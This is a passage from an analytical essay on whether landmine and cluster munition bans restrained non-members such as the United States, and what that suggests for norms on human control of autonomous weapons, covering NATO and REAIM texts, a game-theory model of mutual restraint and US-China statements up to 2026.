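A treaty can affect joint operations even when only some of the allies have joined it. The landmine and cluster munition treaties both forbid members to assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what they prohibit. A Canadian officer on a joint staff may not help plan an American minefield, so American planners who want Canada in the operation have a reason to leave the mines out. The cluster munition treaty is weaker on this point because its negotiators, after American lobbying, added a clause that lets members fight alongside states that might use the weapon. *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique* (Petrova, 2018) reports that campaigners opposed the clause, then accepted it and criticised it strongly to limit its effect.

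A ban also shrinks the market, because the states that join it stop buying the weapon. A state that doesn't join can keep a factory open with its own orders, but each weapon then costs more, and companies with civilian customers may not want the publicity.

An officer who expects politicians or allies to object to mines will plan to hold a position without them and ask for something else. After ten or twenty years, few soldiers have trained with the mines, and a new policy can't restore that experience quickly.

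### American conduct on landmines, 1991 to 2021

The strongest evidence that a ban can reach a state outside it comes from the United States and anti-personnel mines. Adam Bower, a scholar of international relations, and a co-author set out the record in a 2021 article for Just Security:

- **Use:** American forces had not used the mines since the 1991 Gulf War, with one minor exception in Afghanistan in 2002. They controlled no active minefields, since those in Korea belong to South Korean forces.
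- **Production:** The United States had bought no new anti-personnel mines for more than two decades.
- **Transfer:** It had not sold or given any to anyone since 1992.
- **Stockpiles:** It no longer held any "persistent" mines, which stay live indefinitely, in its operational stocks. The remaining mines depended on batteries that nobody could replace, so the stock was slowly expiring.

The Pentagon had also spent more than $2 billion since the late 1990s on research into alternatives to its mines. This spending is better evidence of influence than any speech, because a military that planned to keep using its mines would have had much less reason to pay for replacements.

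American rules on landmines changed far more often than American practice did. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, counts seven American landmine policies since 1996. George W. Bush's administration rejected the treaty in 2004 but gave up persistent mines. In 2014, Barack Obama's administration limited mine use to the Korean peninsula and promised to look for ways to join the treaty. In January 2020, the first Trump administration allowed self-destructing mines anywhere in the world and moved the decision from the president to regional commanders. Joe Biden's administration restored the Obama limits in 2022. Although the United States remained outside the treaty, the Biden administration also copied its language on assistance, pledging that, except in Korea, the United States would not assist, encourage or induce anyone to do what the treaty prohibits.

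The 2020 change to American policy on mines is the most informative because it loosened the rule, but practice did not change. Bower and his co-author found no sign that American forces had used the mines since, and the next budget contained no money for new ones. The policy said that the mines would not be a default option. The Pentagon finished its review in 2018 but did not announce the result until 2020, and Bower and his co-author suggest that officials hesitated to defy international opinion. That is plausible, but the arrival of a new defense secretary may also explain the timing. Eighteen months without a major ground war is also a short period for judging whether the new policy affected the use of mines.

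Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, explains the longer record of US landmine policy through "rhetorical entrapment", in which campaigners exploit the gap between what a government says and what it does. In 1994 Bill Clinton called at the UN for "the eventual elimination" of anti-personnel mines, and critics could then judge every later policy against that aim. Officials responded by conceding some of the critics' points, for instance that mines which stay live for decades are unacceptable. Each concession led the military to look for alternatives and adjust its doctrine and purchases. As alternatives appeared, it became harder to argue that the old mines were indispensable.

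This process also produced something close to a human-control standard. The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so a munition that a soldier sets off by remote control falls outside the definition. The United States had refused to join the treaty, but according to Bower and his co-author, before 2020 the Pentagon designed all its new systems to comply with it by requiring an American soldier to trigger the explosion. They present the design as a matter of compliance, although soldiers also benefit from a minefield that cannot kill their own side.

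The United States last made significant use of mines in 1991 and halted transfers in 1992, at least five years before the treaty existed. The treaty itself therefore can't explain how American restraint began, though it may explain why that restraint lasted and why the United States gave up persistent mines.

The United States also had little need for mines in these years. Mines mainly help a defender hold ground, while American forces were mostly attacking, patrolling or bombing from the air. Russia, which has not joined the treaty either, has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022 despite the same stigma. But Russia had more use for mines because it was fighting along a long front, and it faced less pressure because it had no free domestic campaign and few allies in the treaty. Comparing the two countries therefore can't show whether the United States held back because of pressure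 or because its wars rarely called for mines.

### How selection can imitate success

Researchers can try to get around this problem by comparing many states, but then they have to allow for selection.

Suppose 100 states consider a mine ban. Seventy have never used mines, and 63 of them sign. The other 30 have used them, and only 6 sign. In later wars, the past users lay mines half the time, whether or not they signed, and the other 70 states never do.

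| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Past non-users (70)** | 63 states, none use mines | 7 states, none use mines |
| **Past users (30)** | 6 states, 3 use mines | 24 states, 12 use mines |
| **All states (100)** | 69 states, 3 use mines (4%) | 31 states, 12 use mines (39%) |

The treaty did not change how often states used mines. Signers and non-signers used mines at the same rate among past users, and also among past non-users. In the bottom row, non-signers use mines nine times as often as signers only because the signers were mostly states that had never used them. A researcher who looks only at that row may credit the treaty with the difference.

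Armed groups can show the same pattern. The Sudan People's Liberation Movement/Army, a rebel force, signed a pledge against mines in October 2001. *International Conventions and Non-State Actors* (Gleditsch, Hug and colleagues, 2018) reports that it had already stopped using them. Counting its later restraint as an effect of the pledge would be the mistake shown in the table.

### What happened when governments and rebels signed

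Gleditsch, Simon Hug, Livia Schubiger and Julian Wucherpfennig tried to separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing. They used the work of Geneva Call, an organisation that asks armed groups to sign a "deed of commitment" against mines because only states can join the treaty banning them.

The first model is a game between a government and a rebel group deciding whether to sign a ban on mines. Giving up mines puts the government at a military disadvantage, *w*. Signing first improves its reputation by *r*. If the rebels sign and the government still refuses, its reputation suffers by 2*r*. When *w* is greater than 2*r*, neither side signs, because losing its mines would hurt the government more than even the greatest damage to its reputation. Outsiders can try to raise *r*, but a serious threat of invasion raises *w*, possibly by much more.

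For their statistical analysis, Gleditsch and colleagues paired governments with armed groups in about twenty countries where Geneva Call had worked, including Colombia, India, Iran, Sudan and Turkey. The data record whether either side used mines in each year up to 2009, starting in 2000 for most countries.

A simple model estimated how signing related to mine use, allowing for factors such as the government's earlier use, democracy and whether fighting was under way. A larger model jointly estimated the government's decision to join, the group's decision to sign and the use of mines. It allowed for unmeasured causes that might affect both signing and use, such as a leader's general attitude to the law.

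The table gives the main estimates, with standard errors in brackets. A negative estimate means less mine use. Researchers can confidently tell an estimate from zero only when its size is at least about twice its standard error.

| | Simple model | Model including the decisions to sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Government joins the treaty: its own use** | −0.65 (0.23) | −0.55 (0.44) |
| **More states have ratified: government use** | −0.04 (0.01) | −0.04 (0.01) |
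| **Rebels sign the deed: their own use** | 0.04 (0.31) | −1.02 (0.47) |
| **Government joins the treaty: rebel use** | 0.51 (0.14) | 0.80 (0.34) |

According to the study, the treaty by itself had no notable effect on governments. Those that had used the weapon were much less likely to join, as in the invented example, and the apparent effect of joining was no longer significant once the model included the decision to join.

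The study shows that nobody has demonstrated an effect of joining the treaty, which is a weaker finding than "no effect". The estimate shrank only from −0.65 to −0.55, while its standard error nearly doubled. The usual 95% range runs from about −1.4 to +0.3, so the treaty may have restrained governments considerably or not at all. The simple model had also already allowed for past mine use. That correction would have completely removed the false effect in the invented example, but an effect remained in the real data.

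The measure of mine use is also rough, as the paper acknowledges. It counts all improvised explosive devices, including those set off by remote control, which the treaty permits. A government that replaced its mines with remote-controlled devices would therefore still be counted as using mines.

For states that have not joined a treaty, the number of ratifications matters more. Governments used fewer mines when more countries had ratified the mine ban treaty, whether or not they had joined it themselves. The Peace Science Digest's *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms* suggests that wider support made using mines more damaging to a government's reputation. If so, comparing members with non-members would miss much of the treaty's influence, because both groups would have reduced their use of mines.

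But the number of ratifying states kept rising between 2000 and 2009, so anything else that reduced mine use over those years, such as emptier stockpiles or different kinds of fighting, would produce the same result. The result fits the idea that stigma affects those outside the treaty, but it is weak evidence for it.

Rebels who signed the deed used mines less, but this result appeared only in the larger model, so it depends heavily on the study's assumptions. The study offers two possible explanations, that the groups valued a rare chance of international recognition or that monitoring hurt them more. A major power already has recognition, and no outside body can send inspectors to its bases without its consent. None of the countries in the sample is a military power on the scale of the United States, Russia or China, so the study offers only indirect evidence about such powers.

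### Cluster munitions and the case for restraint

Margarita Petrova is more optimistic, and argues against the view that governments ban only weapons that have become useless. A French general told a meeting at the Senate in 2005 that giving up cluster munitions would mean a significant loss in land defence. The same year, Britain circulated a paper in the CCW on the weapons' military utility. Both countries joined the ban in 2008. Selection can't easily explain why governments gave up a weapon that their own armed forces said they needed.

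Petrova concludes that the bans also "restrained US policy" and damaged its legitimacy. On 19 June 2008, three weeks after negotiators finished the cluster treaty, Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave the military ten years to phase out cluster munitions that left more than one percent of their bomblets unexploded. Congress restricted exports, and in May 2016 the White House blocked a transfer of cluster bombs to Saudi Arabia. Three months later the last American manufacturer, Textron, stopped making them.

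The treaty's influence on US policy is uncertain. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* notes that Defense Secretary William Cohen was already trying to reduce the number of duds in January 2001. According to Pomper, American forces stopped using the weapons in Afghanistan in 2002 and in Iraq in 2003. Gates did add a deadline for getting rid of unreliable munitions, and he signed the order so soon after the talks that they probably influenced it. But he chose a technical standard that let the United States keep the weapon if engineers could improve it, and campaigners called the policy hollow at the time.

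They were largely right. In November 2017, about a year before the deadline, the Pentagon dropped the order, citing the danger of war in Korea. For nine years the order had restricted future weapons but left the existing stock available, so the military abandoned it shortly before it would have restricted that stock too.

The stigma against cluster bombs reduced the number of customers for Textron's guided version, but the bomb's price already made it hard to sell. It cost about $370,000, while a kit to guide an ordinary bomb cost about $25,000.

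As with landmines, American practice changed less than American policy. The United States has not used cluster munitions in its own operations since 2009, according to Human Rights Watch's *US: Cluster Munitions Plan a Deadly Regression*, so dropping the deadline in 2017 did not bring them back into use. But the country did give them to Ukraine, which, like the United States, had not joined the treaty. The first arrived in July 2023, World Politics Review reported.

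### The reversals of 2024 to 2026

American restraint on landmines began to break down under Biden, although his own policy was one of the strictest. In November 2024 his administration agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and it approved a second batch twelve days later. The decision ended a halt on transfers that had lasted more than thirty years and, as the Stimson Center noted, broke the administration's 2022 policy. Ukraine accepted the mines even though it was a member of the treaty. It was trying to hold a long front against a larger army, and neither its membership nor Biden's own policy prevented the transfers.

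On 2 December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went much further. In a memorandum of the Department of War (2025), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, he cancelled the rules that carried out Biden's policy and ordered a new policy within 90 days. An interim policy, effective immediately, sets no geographic limits on mines and lets regional commanders approve their use. It also requires planners to plan for mines being available in major contingencies and halts the destruction of working mines. These last two changes matter most, because much of the earlier restraint came from officers who had learned to plan without mines and from a stock that was running out.

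The interim policy keeps some of the older limits, but not those that came closest to the Mine Ban Treaty. It still prohibits persistent mines. Every mine must destroy itself within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates it. Commanders may approve mines only in "major contingencies or other exceptional circumstances", wording also found in the 2020 policy. Under the memorandum, the United States will follow the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which it has joined.

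Supporters of staying in the CCW could use this as evidence that a weak rule a major power has accepted outlasts a strict one it has rejected. But the protocol permits the self-destructing mines that the United States already owned, so it may have survived because it required so little.

Human Rights Watch's *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), a letter to Hegseth dated 3 April 2026, says that American forces may have scattered mines in or near populated areas in March. Images showed BLU-91/B anti-vehicle mines near villages. These mines come from GATOR, an air-dropped system that can scatter anti-vehicle and anti-personnel mines together.

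The Mine Ban Treaty doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, and the cluster treaty excludes all mines. If the reports are correct and the aircraft dropped only anti-vehicle mines, American forces did nothing that either treaty forbids its members to do. They may have left out anti-personnel mines because of the stigma. If they dropped both kinds, this was the first significant American use of anti-personnel mines in 35 years. A month after Hegseth's deadline for a new policy, Human Rights Watch asked which mines the aircraft had dropped and what American policy now was.

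The Army is also preparing to lay more mines. In July 2026, *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* reported that it was testing an autonomous version of its Volcano dispenser, which can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres (Sampson, 2026). Bower and his co-author had counted American funding for mine clearance as a sign of support for the norm. But *Trump's Anti-DEI Agenda Threatens to Slash Land Mine Disposal Efforts Globally* reported that by October 2026, new conditions on American aid threatened the work of clearance groups (Letman, 2026).

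The United States is also buying cluster munitions again. On 30 September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth up to $829.1 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, for artillery shells that release bomblets. Basmaci and Chappell write in *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* that the public learned of the contract only in February 2026. They contrast the purchase with the words of Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the Middle East, who called Iran's cluster munitions "inherently indiscriminate". American officials evidently still find the stigma attached to these weapons useful against an enemy.

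The purchase also shows how a state can get around a shrinking market. American companies had left the business, so the Pentagon bought from a producer in another state that had not joined the treaty. It needed only one willing government, though buying this way probably took longer and left it with fewer suppliers to choose from.

Some European governments have meanwhile left treaties they once supported. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the Mine Ban Treaty, although the treaty makes no provision for that. About 160 states remain in the Mine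 Ban Treaty, but those that left had the strongest military reasons to want mines.

Finland is the strongest evidence that the Mine Ban Treaty changed what armies stockpile and didn't just attract countries that had no use for mines. Its army had relied on mines to defend a long border, and it did not join until 2012. It then destroyed about a million of them. The change lasted until Russia's invasion of Ukraine convinced the government that it might need mines again.

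The departures also weaken the treaty's influence on the United States, which is not a party. Part of the pressure on it came from its allies' membership, and that pressure is now weakest where American forces would be most likely to want mines. An American commander planning the defence of the Baltic states, for example, no longer has to worry that the treaty bars the host government from helping to lay them.

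### From a banned object to a rule about use

Most human-control standards would be harder to spread this way than a ban on mines, because they restrict how people use a weapon that armies may keep. The closest evidence concerns the general laws of war. *Covenants Without the Sword* (Valentino, Huth and Croco, 2006) examined every war between states from 1900 to 2003 and found that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed no fewer civilians intentionally than states that had not. This held for democracies and for wars in which both sides had signed. The paper argues that armies kill civilians when they expect it to help them win.

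The finding is sobering but not conclusive, because the laws of war may have restrained signers and non-signers alike, which this comparison would miss. The study also covers decisions by governments that were often fighting for survival, and much less is at stake in the everyday design of a drone's controls. A ministry might accept an abort button to protect its reputation even if it would ignore the law to avoid defeat. This is a reason to expect more from rules on peacetime design than from rules on wartime conduct.

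A mine also leaves evidence, because someone who finds it can photograph it and often identify its type, as happened in Iran. By contrast, autonomy may be only a setting on a drone, and the wreckage seldom shows whether it was on. Stigma works badly when nobody can tell who has broken the rule, and allies cannot refuse to assist a practice they don't know about.

Markets and planning would also put less pressure on autonomous weapons than on mines and cluster bombs. A company can close a line that makes only cluster bombs, but cameras, chips and navigation software have civilian buyers, and the same drone may be sold to armies with different rules. Unused mines expire when their batteries run out, so a government that wanted to use mines again after decades of restraint would need new ones. A government that decided to abandon human control might need only new software and some training,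 so it would face fewer obstacles.

Disagreement over which weapons count as autonomous is another obstacle. Negotiators of the cluster munitions treaty faced a similar dispute and began with a broad ban, so any state that wanted an exception had to argue for it. In the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, the burden falls mostly on supporters of each restriction, who have to persuade every other state. A treaty negotiated elsewhere could shift that burden to the members that want exceptions.

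The treaty banning cluster munitions contains an exception that would be awkward for a treaty on autonomy. It allows munitions with fewer than ten bomblets if each bomblet weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and destroys or deactivates itself. The negotiators were worried about wide scattering and unexploded duds, and a bomblet that finds its own target reduces both. The treaty therefore treats a form of autonomous targeting as part of the solution, and an army could cite the exception to defend a more autonomous weapon as the more humane one.

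The Mine Ban Treaty is a better model because it defines the forbidden weapon by what sets it off. It bans mines that detonate when a person approaches, but lets a soldier who sees someone approaching detonate a charge. The American designs from before 2020 show that engineers outside the treaty could work with this distinction. The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons designed to target people would draw a similar line. Inspectors or allies could check whether a weapon has software that recognises people, or whether it lacks any link to an operator. They would have much less to check under a rule that only requires a commander to understand the weapon.

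## Commitments among allies and bargains with rivals

A government can also put pressure directly on another government's armed forces without a treaty. Allies set common standards because their forces have to fight together, while rivals restrain themselves on condition that the other side does too. These commitments don't need ratification, so leaders can make them at a single meeting and their successors can drop them just as quickly.

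### What allies ask of one another

Suppose a shared Dutch and American headquarters uses American software to send targets to a Dutch artillery battery. If Dutch rules require a person to check each target and the software leaves no time for that, the Dutch have to stay out of the operation. American planners who need the battery then have a practical reason to slow the software down. Anti-personnel mines already cause this kind of friction, because the Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to help an ally lay them.

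When allies disagree about rules on human control of autonomous weapons, the army with more to offer usually wins. A small ally that depends on American intelligence and ammunition can't easily make demands about American software, so the common standard tends to follow what the alliance's largest member already does.

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In October 2021 NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles of responsible use for AI, five of which correspond closely to the American ones. The sixth is lawfulness. On human control, NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase taken almost word for word from the Pentagon's. They also call for clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended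 ways. All thirty members at the time agreed to the principles, which don't require a person to approve an attack.

NATO set up a review board in 2022 to turn the principles into a certification standard. That standard could matter more than the principles, because a company that wants to sell to thirty armies has a strong reason to meet requirements they share.

### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the U.S. State Department launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a list of non-binding measures that other governments could endorse. The measures include legal reviews, oversight by senior officials, training, testing, and a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this approach also appears in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon had reissued three weeks earlier.

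The first version of the declaration called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of the directive, and for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The revised text, which the State Department published in November 2023 and other states endorsed, omits both. It still requires that personnel exercise "appropriate care" and that militaries use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". The United States presumably made these cuts to attract more endorsements. If so, its partners did influence the text, by weakening its provisions on human control.

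DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* noted that China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were missing from the first list of endorsers. It guessed that Israel and Ukraine held back because they were using AI in their own wars, which is plausible, but it offered no evidence from either government. China and Russia stayed out even as the number of endorsers soon reached 47, a count Vergun reported in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*.

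### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea began the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which also include companies and academics. Each of the three summits has produced a non-binding text. The table compares these texts with the two earlier commitments.

| | What it asks about human control | Who signed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NATO principles, 2021** | Clear human responsibility; a way to disengage or deactivate | All 30 members at the time | Open only to members |
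| **Political Declaration, November 2023** | A responsible human chain of command; appropriate care; a way to deactivate | 47 states within weeks, including the United States | China, Russia |
| **REAIM, The Hague, 2023** | Human oversight, with allowance for people's limited time and capacity | Over 50 states, including the United States and China | Russia, which was not invited |
| **REAIM, Seoul, 2024** | "Appropriate human involvement"; human control of nuclear decisions | Over 60 states, including the United States | China; Russia, again not invited |
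| **REAIM, A Coruña, 2026** | Software supports human judgement and doesn't replace it; involvement "appropriate" to the situation | 45 states | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel |

Governments sometimes describe these texts as stronger than they are. Spain's Foreign Ministry, which hosted the 2026 summit, lists "meaningful human control" among the principles agreed in Seoul. The wording in the Seoul text is "appropriate human involvement", including measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force. A government could meet that with much less than meaningful human control.

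The 2026 text, *Pathways to Action*, is the most practical of the three. REAIM (2026) recommends that militaries write accountability for AI into their doctrine, tactics and, where relevant, rules of engagement. It also recommends that they keep audit trails and consider naming a chief responsible AI officer. A ministry that followed this advice would have to change its internal rules. But the text lets the degree of human involvement depend on the operation, the function, the technology, the training and fatigue of the people involved, and the risks and benefits. That is consistent with the American position, so the wording on human control was probably not why the United States refused to sign.

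Relations between the United States and Europe were a more likely obstacle. Delegates told Waldersee (2026) that transatlantic tension had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. Her article, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported that only about a third of the countries at the summit agreed to the text on the day. Three weeks later, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, put the number at 40. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45 countries.

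That list includes 24 of NATO's 32 members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland are missing, and all four have left the Mine Ban Treaty. They may see any limit on weapons as a risk while Russia is at war next door, or they may not want to sign a text that the United States has refused to sign. Finland also left the mine treaty but signed in A Coruña, which counts somewhat against the first explanation.

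### Did any signatory change its rules?

It is hard to find a government that credits one of these texts with a change in its military's orders. The United States had its directive before it launched the declaration, and Britain published its policy on military AI in 2022, before the first REAIM summit. In *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), Blanchard and Goussac of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute judged that nobody could yet assess the effect of the REAIM summits and the Political Declaration. They found the outcomes too general to have "normative effect", meaning that a state could not tell from them what it had to do differently. They made an exception for the practical help that the declaration's endorsers give one another.

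That exception suggests looking for influence in small defence ministries that have no policy on AI. Such a ministry may well copy an ally's text because it lacks the lawyers and engineers to draft its own. The change would be real, and the ministry probably would not have made it alone, but it would affect armies that own few autonomous weapons.

The major powers have not kept up their support for the REAIM texts. China endorsed the first but neither of the next two. The United States endorsed the first two but refused the third after a change of president. The US directive on autonomous weapons kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" throughout, so American rules evidently didn't depend on what American diplomats had signed.

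### When mutual restraint pays

Allies share an interest in winning together, but a rival gains if the other side restricts its own weapons, so each rival wants some assurance that the other will hold back too. Game theorists usually study such bargains as a repeated game. In each round, two states each decide whether to keep people in control of their weapons. Human control slows the weapons somewhat, and a state that drops it alone gains an advantage. In the table, the first number in each pair is State A's payoff and the second is State B's.

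| | B keeps control | B drops control |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops control** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the states play only once, each does better by dropping control whatever the other does. State A gets 4 instead of 3 if B keeps control, and 2 instead of 1 if B drops it. Both states reason this way and get 2 each, although they would each get 3 if both kept control.

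Restraint can be worthwhile when two states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each state keeps human control of its weapons until it sees the other drop it, and then drops it for good. The discount factor, *d*, is the weight a government gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is close to 1 for a patient government, and lower for one that expects to lose office or be defeated in a war soon.

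Keeping control for ever is worth 3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *d*). Now suppose that a rival notices a breach only after *k* rounds. The state that cheats collects 4 in each of those rounds and 2 in every later round, for a total of [4(1 − *d*^*k*) + 2*d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds when it is worth at least as much as cheating:

3 ≥ 4 − 2*d*^*k*, or *d*^*k* ≥ 1/2

The term *d*^*k* is the weight that a government with discount factor *d* gives today to the round in which its rival will start to punish it for breaking the bargain. The government will keep the bargain only if that weight is at least one half. This requires *d* to be at least 0.50 if the rival notices a breach after one round, 0.84 if it takes four rounds, and 0.92 if it takes eight. A government with a discount factor of 0.8 would therefore keep the bargain with a rival that notices within three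 rounds, but break it with one that needs four.

A bargain is also harder to sustain when breaking it brings a larger gain. If the payoff for being the only side to drop human control were 6 instead of 4, perhaps because jamming had made remotely piloted drones useless, the condition would become *d*^*k* ≥ 3/4. Sustaining the bargain would then require a discount factor of at least 0.75 if the rival noticed a breach after one round, and at least 0.93 if it took four rounds.

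Detecting breaches is the harder problem for autonomous weapons. A rival can't see a drone's software settings, so *k* may be very large. Outsiders could help by exposing breaches sooner, if someone finds a reliable way to verify human control.

### Reciprocity in past wars

James Morrow, an American political scientist, tested whether armies behave this way in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007). He rated how well each side in the wars between states from 1900 to 1991 followed the rules on matters such as prisoners, poison gas, bombing and the treatment of civilians. A side's conduct tended to match its enemy's, and the match was closer when both had ratified the relevant treaty. Ratification may help because it settles in advance what both sides will count as a breach.

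States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons and worst with those on civilians. Governments decide centrally whether to use gas, and the enemy soon knows if they do. But soldiers can kill civilians without orders, so the other side often can't tell whether a massacre was policy, and retaliation may punish a government for something it didn't want.

This also helps to reconcile Morrow's result with that of Valentino and his colleagues, who found that signing the laws of war made no difference to the intentional killing of civilians. Morrow found compliance weakest on that subject, and reciprocity has more chance to work on others.

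Morrow's evidence is a correlation, and matching conduct can have causes other than reciprocity. Two armies in a desperate war may both break the rules out of desperation, not in response to each other. Reciprocity also spreads breaches as readily as restraint, so it helps only if the two sides begin with restraint.

Autonomous weapons resemble gas in that a ministry decides centrally whether to buy a drone that can choose its own targets, which makes restraint easier to organise. But they also resemble crimes against civilians, because a crew under fire may be able to switch that function on without asking anyone, and the enemy will seldom know whether the crew or its government was responsible.

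### What the model leaves out

In the model, a state punishes only real breaches. In practice, a drone may lose its link and attack the wrong vehicle, or a rival may mistake a skilled pilot for an algorithm. If each side responds to the first suspected breach by permanently abandoning human control, one mistake ends the bargain. A more forgiving rule, such as waiting for a second incident, makes the bargain more likely to survive accidents but gives a state that cheats more time before the other side responds.

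The states also have to agree on what counts as a breach. China's narrow definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon would let it field many systems without considering itself in breach. A bargain between two states also doesn't restrain a third. The United States and China might each keep human control if they had to consider only each other, but American planners also have to consider Russia, and Chinese planners have to consider India.

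Even when the condition on *d* holds, both states in the model may drop human control. If each expects the other to drop it, both will, and neither can do better by changing course alone. A public statement can help even though nobody enforces it, because it gives each government some reason to expect restraint from the other.

The biggest omission is that human control is sometimes a military advantage in itself. A person may notice that a target is a decoy, or that the tanks ahead belong to an ally. Leaders also want to decide for themselves when a crisis turns into a war. If dropping control unilaterally yields only 2.5, a state that gets 3 by keeping control has no reason to cheat, however impatient it is and however long a breach would stay hidden.

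Whether human control helps or hurts depends on the task. An air-defence crew with seconds to react may do better with an automatic system, and so may a drone pilot whose radio link is jammed. Speed matters much less when deciding whether to start a war, and a mistake does far more harm. Governments should therefore find it easiest to promise human control over the largest decisions, where they would probably keep it anyway.

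Something similar happened with short-range nuclear weapons in 1991. In September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched ones, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded within about a week with similar Soviet measures. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. But the Soviet Union was falling apart, and both leaders had reason to want those weapons secured regardless of what the other did.

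### The American and Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's official summary included the same point, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper.

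The groundwork took about a year. China had suspended high-level military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The United States Institute of Peace records that Biden and Xi agreed to resume the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The two governments then held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The United States, Britain and France had promised by 2022 to keep their own nuclear weapons under human control, and shortly before the Geneva talks a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

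Two months before Lima, China declined to endorse the REAIM text in Seoul, although that text contained a similar sentence on nuclear weapons. China may have objected to other parts of the text, or Xi may have preferred to make the promise directly to an American president.

The statement was new for China, but it probably changed no one's plans. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called human control "a good place to start" and told reporters that neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). It would therefore be a selection error to credit the statement with keeping humans in control.

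The statement may still have been useful. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) argues that it eased worries that the major powers might automate launch decisions, and showed they could agree on the subject at all. A Chinese planner who fears an automated American launch has a reason to automate China's response, so reassurance can help even if the fear is mistaken. But the text covers only the final decision, so a president could comply with it while personally ordering a launch based on warnings and options that software had produced.

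Neither country was willing to repeat the commitment in a wider forum. In 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons. Every nuclear-armed state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS. The REAIM text of February 2026 left out human control of nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes the omission to nuclear states' reluctance to accept conditions on their arsenals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the United States had accepted a sentence on human control in Seoul.

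### From Lima to Shenzhen

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi discussed a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit*. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. Neither measure restricts weapons, but a working line between the two militaries would help with accidents, which the Lima statement did not address. If a Chinese drone attacked an American ship by mistake, Beijing could explain before Washington responded.

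The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two rather different ways: that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

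The radar-hunting Harpy illustrates the difference. The broader version might require someone to take part in the weapon's choice of each radar, while the narrower one would let the munitions choose radars on their own once a general had ordered the campaign. Hardly any government would want software to start a major operation, so governments give up almost nothing by keeping the narrower promise.

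Beijing's account doesn't confirm even that much. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", but it mentioned no agreement on military operations. Neither that report nor Bessent's quoted remarks referred to nuclear weapons, so it isn't clear that Trump and Xi reaffirmed the Lima statement, though a nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

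The meeting in Shenzhen fell in the same week as the CCW conference in Geneva, where the United States was resisting binding rules on autonomous weapons. That resistance is consistent with the US promise to China if the promise covers only the start of major operations. If Bessent's broader version were accurate, American diplomats would have been resisting a weaker rule than the one their president had just accepted.

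Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If a joint text named the operations it covered, each military could write its terms into orders and recognise a breach by the other side.

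## Public campaigns, exposure and opinion

Campaign groups, unlike allies and rivals, have little to offer a government in return for restraint. They try instead to make a weapon so embarrassing that ministers would rather give it up than defend it. This worked for landmines in the 1990s, and most later campaigns, including the one on autonomous weapons, have copied the method.

### The landmine model

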